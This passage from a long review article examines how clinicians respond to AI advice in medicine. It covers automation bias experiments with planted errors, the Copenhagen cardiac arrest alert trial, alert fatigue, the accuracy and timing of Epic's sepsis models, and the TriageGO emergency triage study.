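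Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI in half of the design and to an experienced radiologist in the other half. The 138 radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. Attributing the advice to an AI rather than a radiologist made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

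This supports the objection but is not conclusive. A modest effect of the label could have gone undetected, and without a group that received no advice, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from good advice helping. In a follow-up with the same materials, however, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when they believed that it came from an AI. People may place extra trust in machines until they see one make a mistake, but neither study tested that directly.

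Gaube and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. Of the internal and emergency medicine physicians, 42% got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, and 17% got both right. Among radiologists, about 28% got both wrong and about 28% got both right. Radiologists also rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they were no less likely to follow it. Clinicians who say they distrust AI may therefore be no better at catching its errors.

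The dispute makes little difference to the patient. The advisory label implies that the nurse will catch a wrong grade, but a nurse who defers to the tool misses the error, whether the nurse defers to computers in particular or would have deferred to anybody. The dispute matters more to a hospital choosing a remedy. If any early suggestion can mislead, teaching nurses about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem, and the hospital should also consider when the nurse sees the suggestion.

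### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians stop following a bad tool once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. In fact the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The physician decided whether to give the drug to each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

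In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

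Physicians treated, on average, about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so treating ten fewer patients meant about five fewer recoveries.

The physicians' choices also made the AI look right. Because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug, about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To detect the error, a physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. A triage score could look correct for a similar reason. Patients at level 2 get tests and treatment sooner, and a chart full of tests and treatment makes the level look justified.

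That cannot be the whole explanation, because the drug in the second experiment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered no matter whom the physicians treated. The 118 physicians still accepted the false labels and came to believe that the drug worked. They gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

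Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no charts to consult and could assume that somebody had tested the AI. Doctors are usually right to follow established classifications. This defence is stronger for the first few patients than for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The experiments also do not settle whether wrong advice affects people differently when it comes from a machine. The same team found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, in which the labels were not presented as the work of an AI. That fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the two studies differed in their participants as well as in how the labels were presented.

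### Nurses, crisis calls and trauma teams

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave triage nurses wrong acuity levels and counted how many they accepted. The closest experiments involved other decisions or other staff.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online pilot with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and chose whether to accept or reject the recommendation. In 11 of the cases, the recommendation was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted exactly half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and more than 80% of the correct ones, so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

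Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation before they learned whether it was correct. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so the group as a whole sensed a difference in quality. But lower trust did not reliably lead to rejection, as was also true of the radiologists who thought less of AI advice. Participants kept accepting errors even though they saw the right answer after every case and lost points for each mistake.

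The pilot is weak evidence about triage. A survey company recruited the participants, and nobody checked their licenses. The task was also diagnosis, whereas nurses usually grade urgency. Dermatologists did better in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, which Choudhury and colleagues cite. The 223 dermatologists (unrelated to the 223 physicians above) relied rather little on AI, and relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

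In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested a decision closer to dispatch. They asked 438 clinicians to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decide whether to send medical help or the police. They randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Without AI, clinicians showed no measurable bias. Some clinicians received recommendations from a language model that the researchers had trained to favor the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. In that group, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention.

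The wording of the advice changed the result. When the same biased model flagged a risk of violence but did not recommend calling the police, clinicians' decisions showed no significant bias. They still made some use of flags from an unbiased model. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that clinicians can use a tool and filter out its errors. It also suggests that pre-filling a triage level of "3" is riskier than noting that a heart rate is high.

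Wrong advice also seems to do less harm when it comes late. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 trauma clinicians listen to reports on injured children and decide, before a countdown ended, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI gave recommendations in half of the cases, and a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations.

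Timing helps to explain this, because the recommendations appeared only at the end of the report, when most clinicians had already made up their minds. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, clinicians had moved on before it appeared. In the other 71, they switched to a wrong answer only twice. In 12 of those 71, they had not yet answered when the recommendation appeared. They then chose correctly in six and incorrectly in six, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The study is therefore mainly evidence about advice that arrives after a decision, whereas a triage grade already filled in on the form reaches the nurse before the decision.

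Results like these are one reason the literature looks inconsistent. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found evidence of automation bias in many studies and little or none in others. They attribute much of the conflict to differences in tasks and users that researchers describe poorly.

### From planted errors to a working ward

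Researchers can test whether wrong advice causes worse decisions by planting errors in it. Participants in the Pakistani trial were randomly assigned to receive the flawed advice, so it very probably caused their lower scores. Cause is harder to establish on a ward, where a tool tends to be wrong about difficult patients whom clinicians might have misjudged anyway. If trained physicians with time to spare follow wrong advice in an experiment when they are free to ignore it, a hospital cannot assume that training and that freedom will be enough to protect patients.

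These experiments cannot show how many patients a tool would harm, because that depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the pilot with nurses, more than half of the recommendations were wrong and participants accepted about half of those, so accepted errors made up 26% of all decisions. If the tool had been wrong 2.3% of the time and participants had still accepted half of its errors, accepted errors would have made up about 1.2% of decisions.

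*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and gave a worse answer as a result. This is a tenth of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all readings. If a tool misled staff at the same rate in an emergency department with 100,000 visits a year, it would mislead them about more than 200 patients.

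The share of errors that people follow may also depend on how often the tool is wrong. Participants who notice several mistakes within an hour have good reason to trust a tool less than a nurse whose tool has been right for weeks. Experiments with many planted errors could therefore exaggerate the total harm while underestimating how often staff would follow a rare error. Dratsch and colleagues partly addressed this by starting with ten correct suggestions, but reading ten mammograms is not equivalent to using a tool for weeks.

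Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a model's own mistakes. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them the model's answer with passages from its sources and let them revise. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the model was wrong.

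Nearly all of those reversals happened when the physician thought a cited passage supported the model's answer. Physicians abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 such decisions, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. This matters for the American exemption for decision support, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation. The physicians here did review it, and a passage on the right topic persuaded many of them of a wrong answer. However, the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary citation quality.

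The physicians kept 65% of the correct answers that the model contradicted. In the invented department with 200 critically ill patients, the tool missed 30, and a nurse who judged independently caught 80% of those. If the nurse kept that correct judgment only 65% of the time, she would catch roughly 52%, and the pair would miss about 14 or 15 patients instead of 6. Nobody has measured how often clinicians doing triage keep a correct judgment that a tool contradicts.

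Written cases also differ from a ward in ways that could make experiments overstate or understate the effect of wrong advice. Participants cannot get more information than the case provides, whereas a nurse on a ward who doubts a "3" can look at the patient again, repeat the blood pressure or ask a colleague, and other staff may notice the error later. But participants also have no queue and no other patients to watch, and they know that researchers are studying their decisions.

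Some older evidence comes from the care of real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. These clinicians rejected the software's errors more often than the nurses in the online pilot did.

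## Do clinicians ignore advice that is right?

Clinicians do dismiss correct alerts, but less often than high override rates suggest. Many of the alerts they dismiss are false, and many of the correct ones concern problems they have already spotted. A correct alert helps only if the clinician would otherwise have missed the problem or found it later.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The clearest test is an older one that used emergency calls from 2018 and 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied the nurses and paramedics who answer Copenhagen's 112 line. A dispatcher who recognizes a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

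During each call, a machine learning model estimated every second how likely it was that the patient was in cardiac arrest, based on the words spoken so far. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

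The model flagged 654 calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests meeting the trial's criteria. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). The difference is not statistically significant, whether judged by the published P value of 0.15 or by the value of about 0.23 that a simple comparison of the counts gives. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest in both groups, and they started giving chest compression instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without.

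This does not prove that the alert was useless. The difference was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +7, which is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a worthwhile benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the model and dispatchers. That gain turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without the alert already recognized 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. To detect a gain of 2.6 points reliably, the trial would have needed about 3,500 confirmed arrests, or about seven years of cases at the rate Copenhagen collected them.

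Dispatchers did so well without the alert because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged. They recognized 77.5% of all confirmed arrests in the calls that the model processed. The arrests that the model could detect were evidently easier for people to recognize too, so there was less room for the alert to improve recognition.

Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognized 54 more arrests if they had obeyed every alert. In 32 of those cases, the system had suppressed the alert, so the dispatcher never saw it. In the other 22, the dispatcher was shown an alert but did not recognize the arrest. Those 22 cases make up 6.9% of the correct alerts shown, close to the 7% dismissed in the invented example of the joint miss rate.

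The same numbers roughly show how often an alert changed a dispatcher's mind. Dispatchers missed 9.5% of the flagged arrests when they got no alert and 6.9% when they did. If the whole difference was due to the alerts, they led dispatchers to recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. The true share could be anywhere from none to about 70%.

The trial did not establish why dispatchers missed those 22. One plausible reason is that the caller said the patient was breathing, which would have looked like good evidence against the alert. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 30% and 60% of patients in cardiac arrest gasp, and that callers and dispatchers often mistake this for normal breathing.

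### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity), while dispatchers identified 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the model's alerts were right, whereas dispatchers were right in 55.8% of the calls they judged to be cardiac arrests. The model correctly left 97.4% of other calls unflagged (its specificity), but most of its alerts were still false because only 1,110 of the calls (0.7%) were cardiac arrests.

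| | Cardiac arrest | Something else | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | – |
| Flagged by the model | about 944 | about 4,366 | 17.8% |
| Flagged by dispatchers | about 860 | about 672 | about 56% |

The model wrongly flagged just 2.6% of the calls that were not arrests, but 2.6% of 167,939 is far more than 85% of 1,110. In general,

positive predictive value = s·p / (s·p + (1 − q)(1 − p))

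where s is the sensitivity, q the specificity and p the share of patients who have the condition. If one call in ten had been a cardiac arrest, the same model would have been right in about 78% of its alerts. For half of its alerts to be right at Copenhagen's actual rate, it would have needed a specificity of about 99.4%.

So a dispatcher who dismisses an alert is usually correct. But the chance of a cardiac arrest is about 0.7% before an alert and about 18% after it, or 27 times as high. If the dispatcher can hear the patient talking, the alert is false. Otherwise, a sensible response would be to ask again about the patient's breathing and dismiss the alert only if the answer is reassuring.

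How readily to dismiss alerts also depends on the resources needed to act on them. Sending the full response to every flagged call would have meant 1,519 more emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each of the 54 additional arrests recognized. Many people would accept this for a condition in which minutes matter, but it assumes that the service has ambulances and physicians to spare. Recognizing an arrest also doesn't guarantee that the patient survives.

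### Alert fatigue and override rates

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after receiving too many of them. Reported override rates are high. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2026, puts the upper end for medication alerts above 90% and describes how dismissing false alerts can become a habit that makes clinicians overlook true ones. Both papers rely largely on older studies and concern prescribing rather than triage.

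Even an override rate above 90% can reflect good judgment. The 2025 review describes a hospital whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A clinician with perfect judgment would have followed the 4 or so that mattered and dismissed the other 44, for an override rate of 92%. A clinician who dismissed all 4 important alerts and followed only 4 trivial ones would have had the same rate.

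*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, because the message might be a duplicate or the clinician might know of a good reason to make an exception. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) criticizes much of the research for inferring fatigue from overrides and response times without establishing whether clinicians considered the content of the alerts.

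There is some evidence that the number of alerts affects how clinicians respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, the study relied partly on self-reports and compared nurses at a single point in time. Nurses who received more alerts may also have worked on busier wards or received less accurate alerts, which could explain the difference.

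The number of alerts probably doesn't explain the Copenhagen result. The trial assigned 2,581 calls to a visible alert over 16 months, or about five a day for the entire dispatch center. Dispatchers had little chance to tire of so few alerts, though they could still have learned that most were false.

### Did Epic's sepsis alerts come too late?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It often develops over hours, and clinicians may start treating it before the patient meets the formal criteria. A sepsis alert can therefore be correct but give them no new information.

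Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model repeatedly scores each patient's record from 0 to 100, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside validation covering 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

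Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined timing more closely in a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which covered 77,582 stays, 4.9% of them involving sepsis. They first counted every score up to discharge. Then they excluded scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally those from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that somebody already suspected it. The table's first results column gives the probability that the model scored a random patient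 with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores included | Ranking accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were right, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage was no more informative than picking a patient at random. The model had apparently relied on signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for its poor performance.

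The original model did no better in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested it in two county emergency departments in Houston and found a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median lead time of zero minutes. Clinicians who ignored these alerts would often have missed nothing useful. Epic disputed the broader criticism. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the model within different workflows and published evidence that it improved patient outcomes. That is possible even if the model predicts poorly, because an alert could remind staff to finish treatment they had been slow to start.

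Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, and it performed better than the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. When the new model was right, it typically flagged patients 1.4 hours before clinicians first showed suspicion at one system and up to 7.1 hours before at another, which is enough time for an alert to matter.

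One weakness of this evidence is that staff at the four health systems could see the alerts. An alert might prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model could have helped make its own predictions look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing staff the alerts. Its ranking accuracy was 0.89 overall, and did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test. The second version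 therefore detects sepsis before clinicians act, although part of its accuracy still depends on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

False alerts remain common. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases in the Massachusetts study, staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. The burden looks heavier if each score is counted separately, because the model rescores patients every 15 minutes and may flag a patient days before sepsis begins. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar gap for the second version at Tufts, where the positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient but 4% per prediction. The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse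 experiences when an alert appears, at least where the hospital leaves the response to the nurse's judgment.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organizations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

### Tools that changed what staff did

Call software has improved since the Copenhagen trial, but much of the newer evidence comes from recordings. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that an AI coach for chest compressions outperformed human dispatchers in every comparison on recordings of real 911 calls. For stroke, *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* cites a model that raised sensitivity from 52.7% to 63.0% and positive predictive value from 17.1% to 24.9%. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, a Norwegian evaluation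 by Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), was also retrospective. The Copenhagen model looked better than dispatchers on recordings too, so these results do not show that dispatchers would act on the advice.

In a Swedish trial, a tool did change dispatchers' choices, using their notes and the answers they had recorded instead of the call's audio. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients and used the software to compare them. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose someone else.

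Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient the model chose in 80.9% of cases when they could see its advice, and in 54.0% when they could not. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have scored 55.7%, partly because ties counted as correct. This benefit to patients was much less clear than the effect on dispatchers' choices. It was only just statistically significant (P = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that even a different random seed when filling in missing data could move it to either side of the significance threshold.

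These dispatchers had asked for the advice when they needed to choose. Some may have repeated the comparison when the software showed no advice, since more of the abandoned comparisons came from the group without advice. False alarms in the Copenhagen sense could not occur, because one patient had to go first whatever the software recommended, and following the advice required no extra ambulance. Compliance also did not clearly decline over nearly four years.

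Dispatchers still overruled good advice. Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have chosen correctly in 72.2% of cases if they had always followed the model. A color on the screen showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The model was right 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, yet dispatchers followed it about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). They would have done better to overrule it only when its confidence was low.

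Results from hospitals are mixed. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested an alert for children at high risk of septic shock in four pediatric emergency departments. The departments switched on the alert in random order, and it made almost no difference to early treatment. The shares of children treated were 39.0% and 38.9%, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

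Some of the more successful systems involved a second person. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomized study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a flag in the record also sent an automatic notification to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In another hospital program, a high deterioration score triggered a short meeting between a nurse and a physician. The review that reported the pediatric results estimates that patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care than those just below it. Neither study can separate the effect of the alert from that of the extra person. A second person also doesn't explain every improvement, because a sepsis alert in a Thai trial raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour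 from 60.1% to 68.4%, and the trial's description mentions no second person.

Studies that compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they ignored are less reliable. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), staff on Korean wards reassessed or treated 48.4% of flagged patients within 24 hours. Of those patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. Patients were not randomly assigned to get a response, so the two groups may have differed from the start. About 98% of the patients who got no response did not have the cardiac arrest that the model was meant to predict.

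The largest benefit in a randomized trial came from CONCERN, an early warning system that Columbia University researchers helped develop. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, across 74 units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95% on units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. CONCERN scores patients by how often and when nurses assess them, because nurses check more often on patients who worry them. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the whole care team sees the score, which is updated hourly.

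CONCERN thus relies on clinicians' suspicion, as Epic's first model did. But Epic's alerts often came after clinicians had already acted on that suspicion, whereas CONCERN can pass a nurse's worry on to a physician who has not yet noticed anything wrong.

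## What happened when emergency departments adopted AI triage scores?

After nurses in three emergency departments in the northeastern United States began to see urgency grades suggested by an AI tool, they gave high-urgency grades to more of the critically ill patients without giving more such grades overall. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025), reports these results from 174,648 visits during the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department adopted the tool, TriageGO. Unlike sepsis and cardiac arrest alerts, which interrupt staff about a few patients, TriageGO suggests a grade for everyone who arrives.

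### How the tool arrives at a level

TriageGO estimates three probabilities for each patient: needing critical care, defined as admission to intensive care or death in hospital; having emergency surgery within 12 hours of the department's decision to admit or discharge them; and being admitted to the hospital (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*). The model uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. Each department has its own version.

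The software then turns the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, it suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the probability of admission. The Emergency Severity Index instead separates those lower levels by how many kinds of resource the visit will use. A patient who needs blood tests and a scan but will almost certainly go home belongs at level 3 under the index, while TriageGO might suggest level 4.

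Within seconds, the nurse sees the suggested level and a short explanation in ordinary language. The explanation comes from Shapley values, which divide a prediction into the amount each input contributed. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), the software asked nurses whether they agreed, and they also assigned their own grade as usual. Disagreeing therefore took little extra work, an advantage over a pre-filled box. Time was probably still short, since triage nurses have about three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

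For the 28-year-old with abdominal pain, the model's inputs would include her heart rate of 120 and her low blood pressure, which are good grounds for a high-risk score. But they don't include the date of her last period. If she arrived before her vital signs had changed, the model would calculate her score without the most important clue available to the nurse.

### The six months before and after

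| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing critical care who got level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Patients needing emergency surgery who got level 1 or 2 | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| All visits graded level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All visits graded level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All visits graded level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Time from arrival to the first care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
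| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After the departments adopted AI triage scores, the share of patients needing critical care whom triage missed fell from 21.2% to 16.9%, about a fifth. A department can always lower this share by rating more patients as urgent, but these departments rated about the same number as before. Levin and colleagues' counts imply 22,769 high-acuity grades before adoption and 22,721 after, although visits grew by about 7,800.

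Triage of patients who needed emergency surgery did not measurably improve, as the small drop in the table is not statistically significant. About six in ten of these patients still started at level 3 or below, even though surgery is one of the outcomes that TriageGO predicts. Some, such as a stable patient with early appendicitis, could probably wait safely. The 28-year-old needed immediate care for a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which usually requires an operation, so she may belong to the group for whom the tool made no measurable difference.

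The largest change was at the other end of the scale, where low-acuity grades rose from 19,934 to 32,300. Some of the 7,800 additional visitors may have had minor problems, but even if all of them did, about 4,500 of the extra low-acuity grades would remain unexplained. Level 3 grades fell by about the same number. The software separates the lower levels differently, which probably accounts for part of this shift.

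Moving people out of level 3 shortens their wait if they can go to a fast stream, and it frees beds for others. The move is risky for a patient who is sicker than the grade suggests, because fast streams often have no beds and are meant for people who will be sent home. The 16.9% miss rate doesn't distinguish a critically ill patient at level 3 from one at level 5, so misses could have become both rarer and more serious.

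### Nurses who agreed and nurses who didn't

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Those with high agreement rates generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while those with low rates did worse than the tool on every measure.

The result for the first group is impressive because a nurse who accepted every suggestion would only match the tool's score. To beat it, nurses have to disagree sometimes, and their disagreements have to do more good than harm. The experiments with planted errors gave little reason to expect this from busy staff. Here it happened with real patients on ordinary shifts, in departments where triage had improved since the tool arrived. This study is the strongest evidence so far that a triage nurse and a triage tool can work better together than either does alone.

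The freedom to disagree can make triage less accurate. By the study's measures, patients of the second group of nurses would have received more accurate grades if the nurses had accepted every suggestion.

It is tempting to conclude that nurses should agree with the tool more often. But good nurses would agree with a good tool even if they never looked at it, because both are usually right. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs level 1 or 2. If the tool is right for a share a of patients, the nurse is right for a share b, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

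agreement = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers patients whom both get right, and the second covers patients whom both get wrong. Suppose the tool is right 85% of the time. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it for 78% of patients, and a nurse who is right 70% of the time will agree for 64%. The nurse who agrees more often is more accurate than the tool, while the other is less accurate. Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern, but in this invented example neither nurse used the tool's score.

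In a passage quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*, Taylor and colleagues likewise suggest that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision support tool), and so were better at telling when to go along with it. If so, pressing those nurses to agree more would remove the disagreements that made them more accurate than the tool. The less accurate nurses might benefit from following it more often, but only up to the tool's accuracy.

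The improvement after the tool arrived is some evidence that it influenced grades. A stronger test would hide the suggestion for a random half of patients, as the Swedish ambulance trial did for dispatchers, and compare each nurse's grades with and without it.

A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York gives less reason to think that adding nurses' predictions improves a model's. More than 500 triage nurses predicted whether their patients would be admitted, and researchers compared their answers with those of a model trained on over a million earlier visits. The comparison covered nearly 50,000 visits in two months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, the model identified 70.8%, and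 combining their predictions was no better than using the model alone.

The findings of the two studies can both be right. The Mount Sinai study looked at admission, while the TriageGO study looked at urgency. The Mount Sinai figures also describe nurses on average, whereas only some of the TriageGO nurses beat the tool. In addition, the Mount Sinai researchers combined the nurses' judgments with the software's predictions themselves. A nurse at a triage desk can choose when to overrule the software, and may know which of their own hunches are worth acting on.

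### Could something else explain the improvement?

Taylor and colleagues compared each department with its own past and did not randomly assign departments or patients to the tool, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results.

The season is one possible explanation, which Taylor and colleagues mention. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023. If the first and last departments started on those two dates, both compared a period that included winter with one that included summer. The first department's earlier period would also have included a pandemic winter. The mix of critically ill patients changes with the season, and some illnesses are easier to recognize at triage than others.

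In the study, critically ill patients also moved to critical care more than two hours sooner than before, which suggests that more than triage had changed. Earlier recognition could explain some of that, but the time saved on arrival was only four minutes, and a triage tool can't free up intensive care beds.

The three departments adopted the scores at different times, so a single event is less likely to explain the change in all of them. They also became faster while treating more people, and Levin and colleagues report that they had no extra staff or space. After statistical adjustment for other differences between the periods before and after adoption, 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved per visit remained. The adjustment covers only measured differences, and all three departments belong to one health system.

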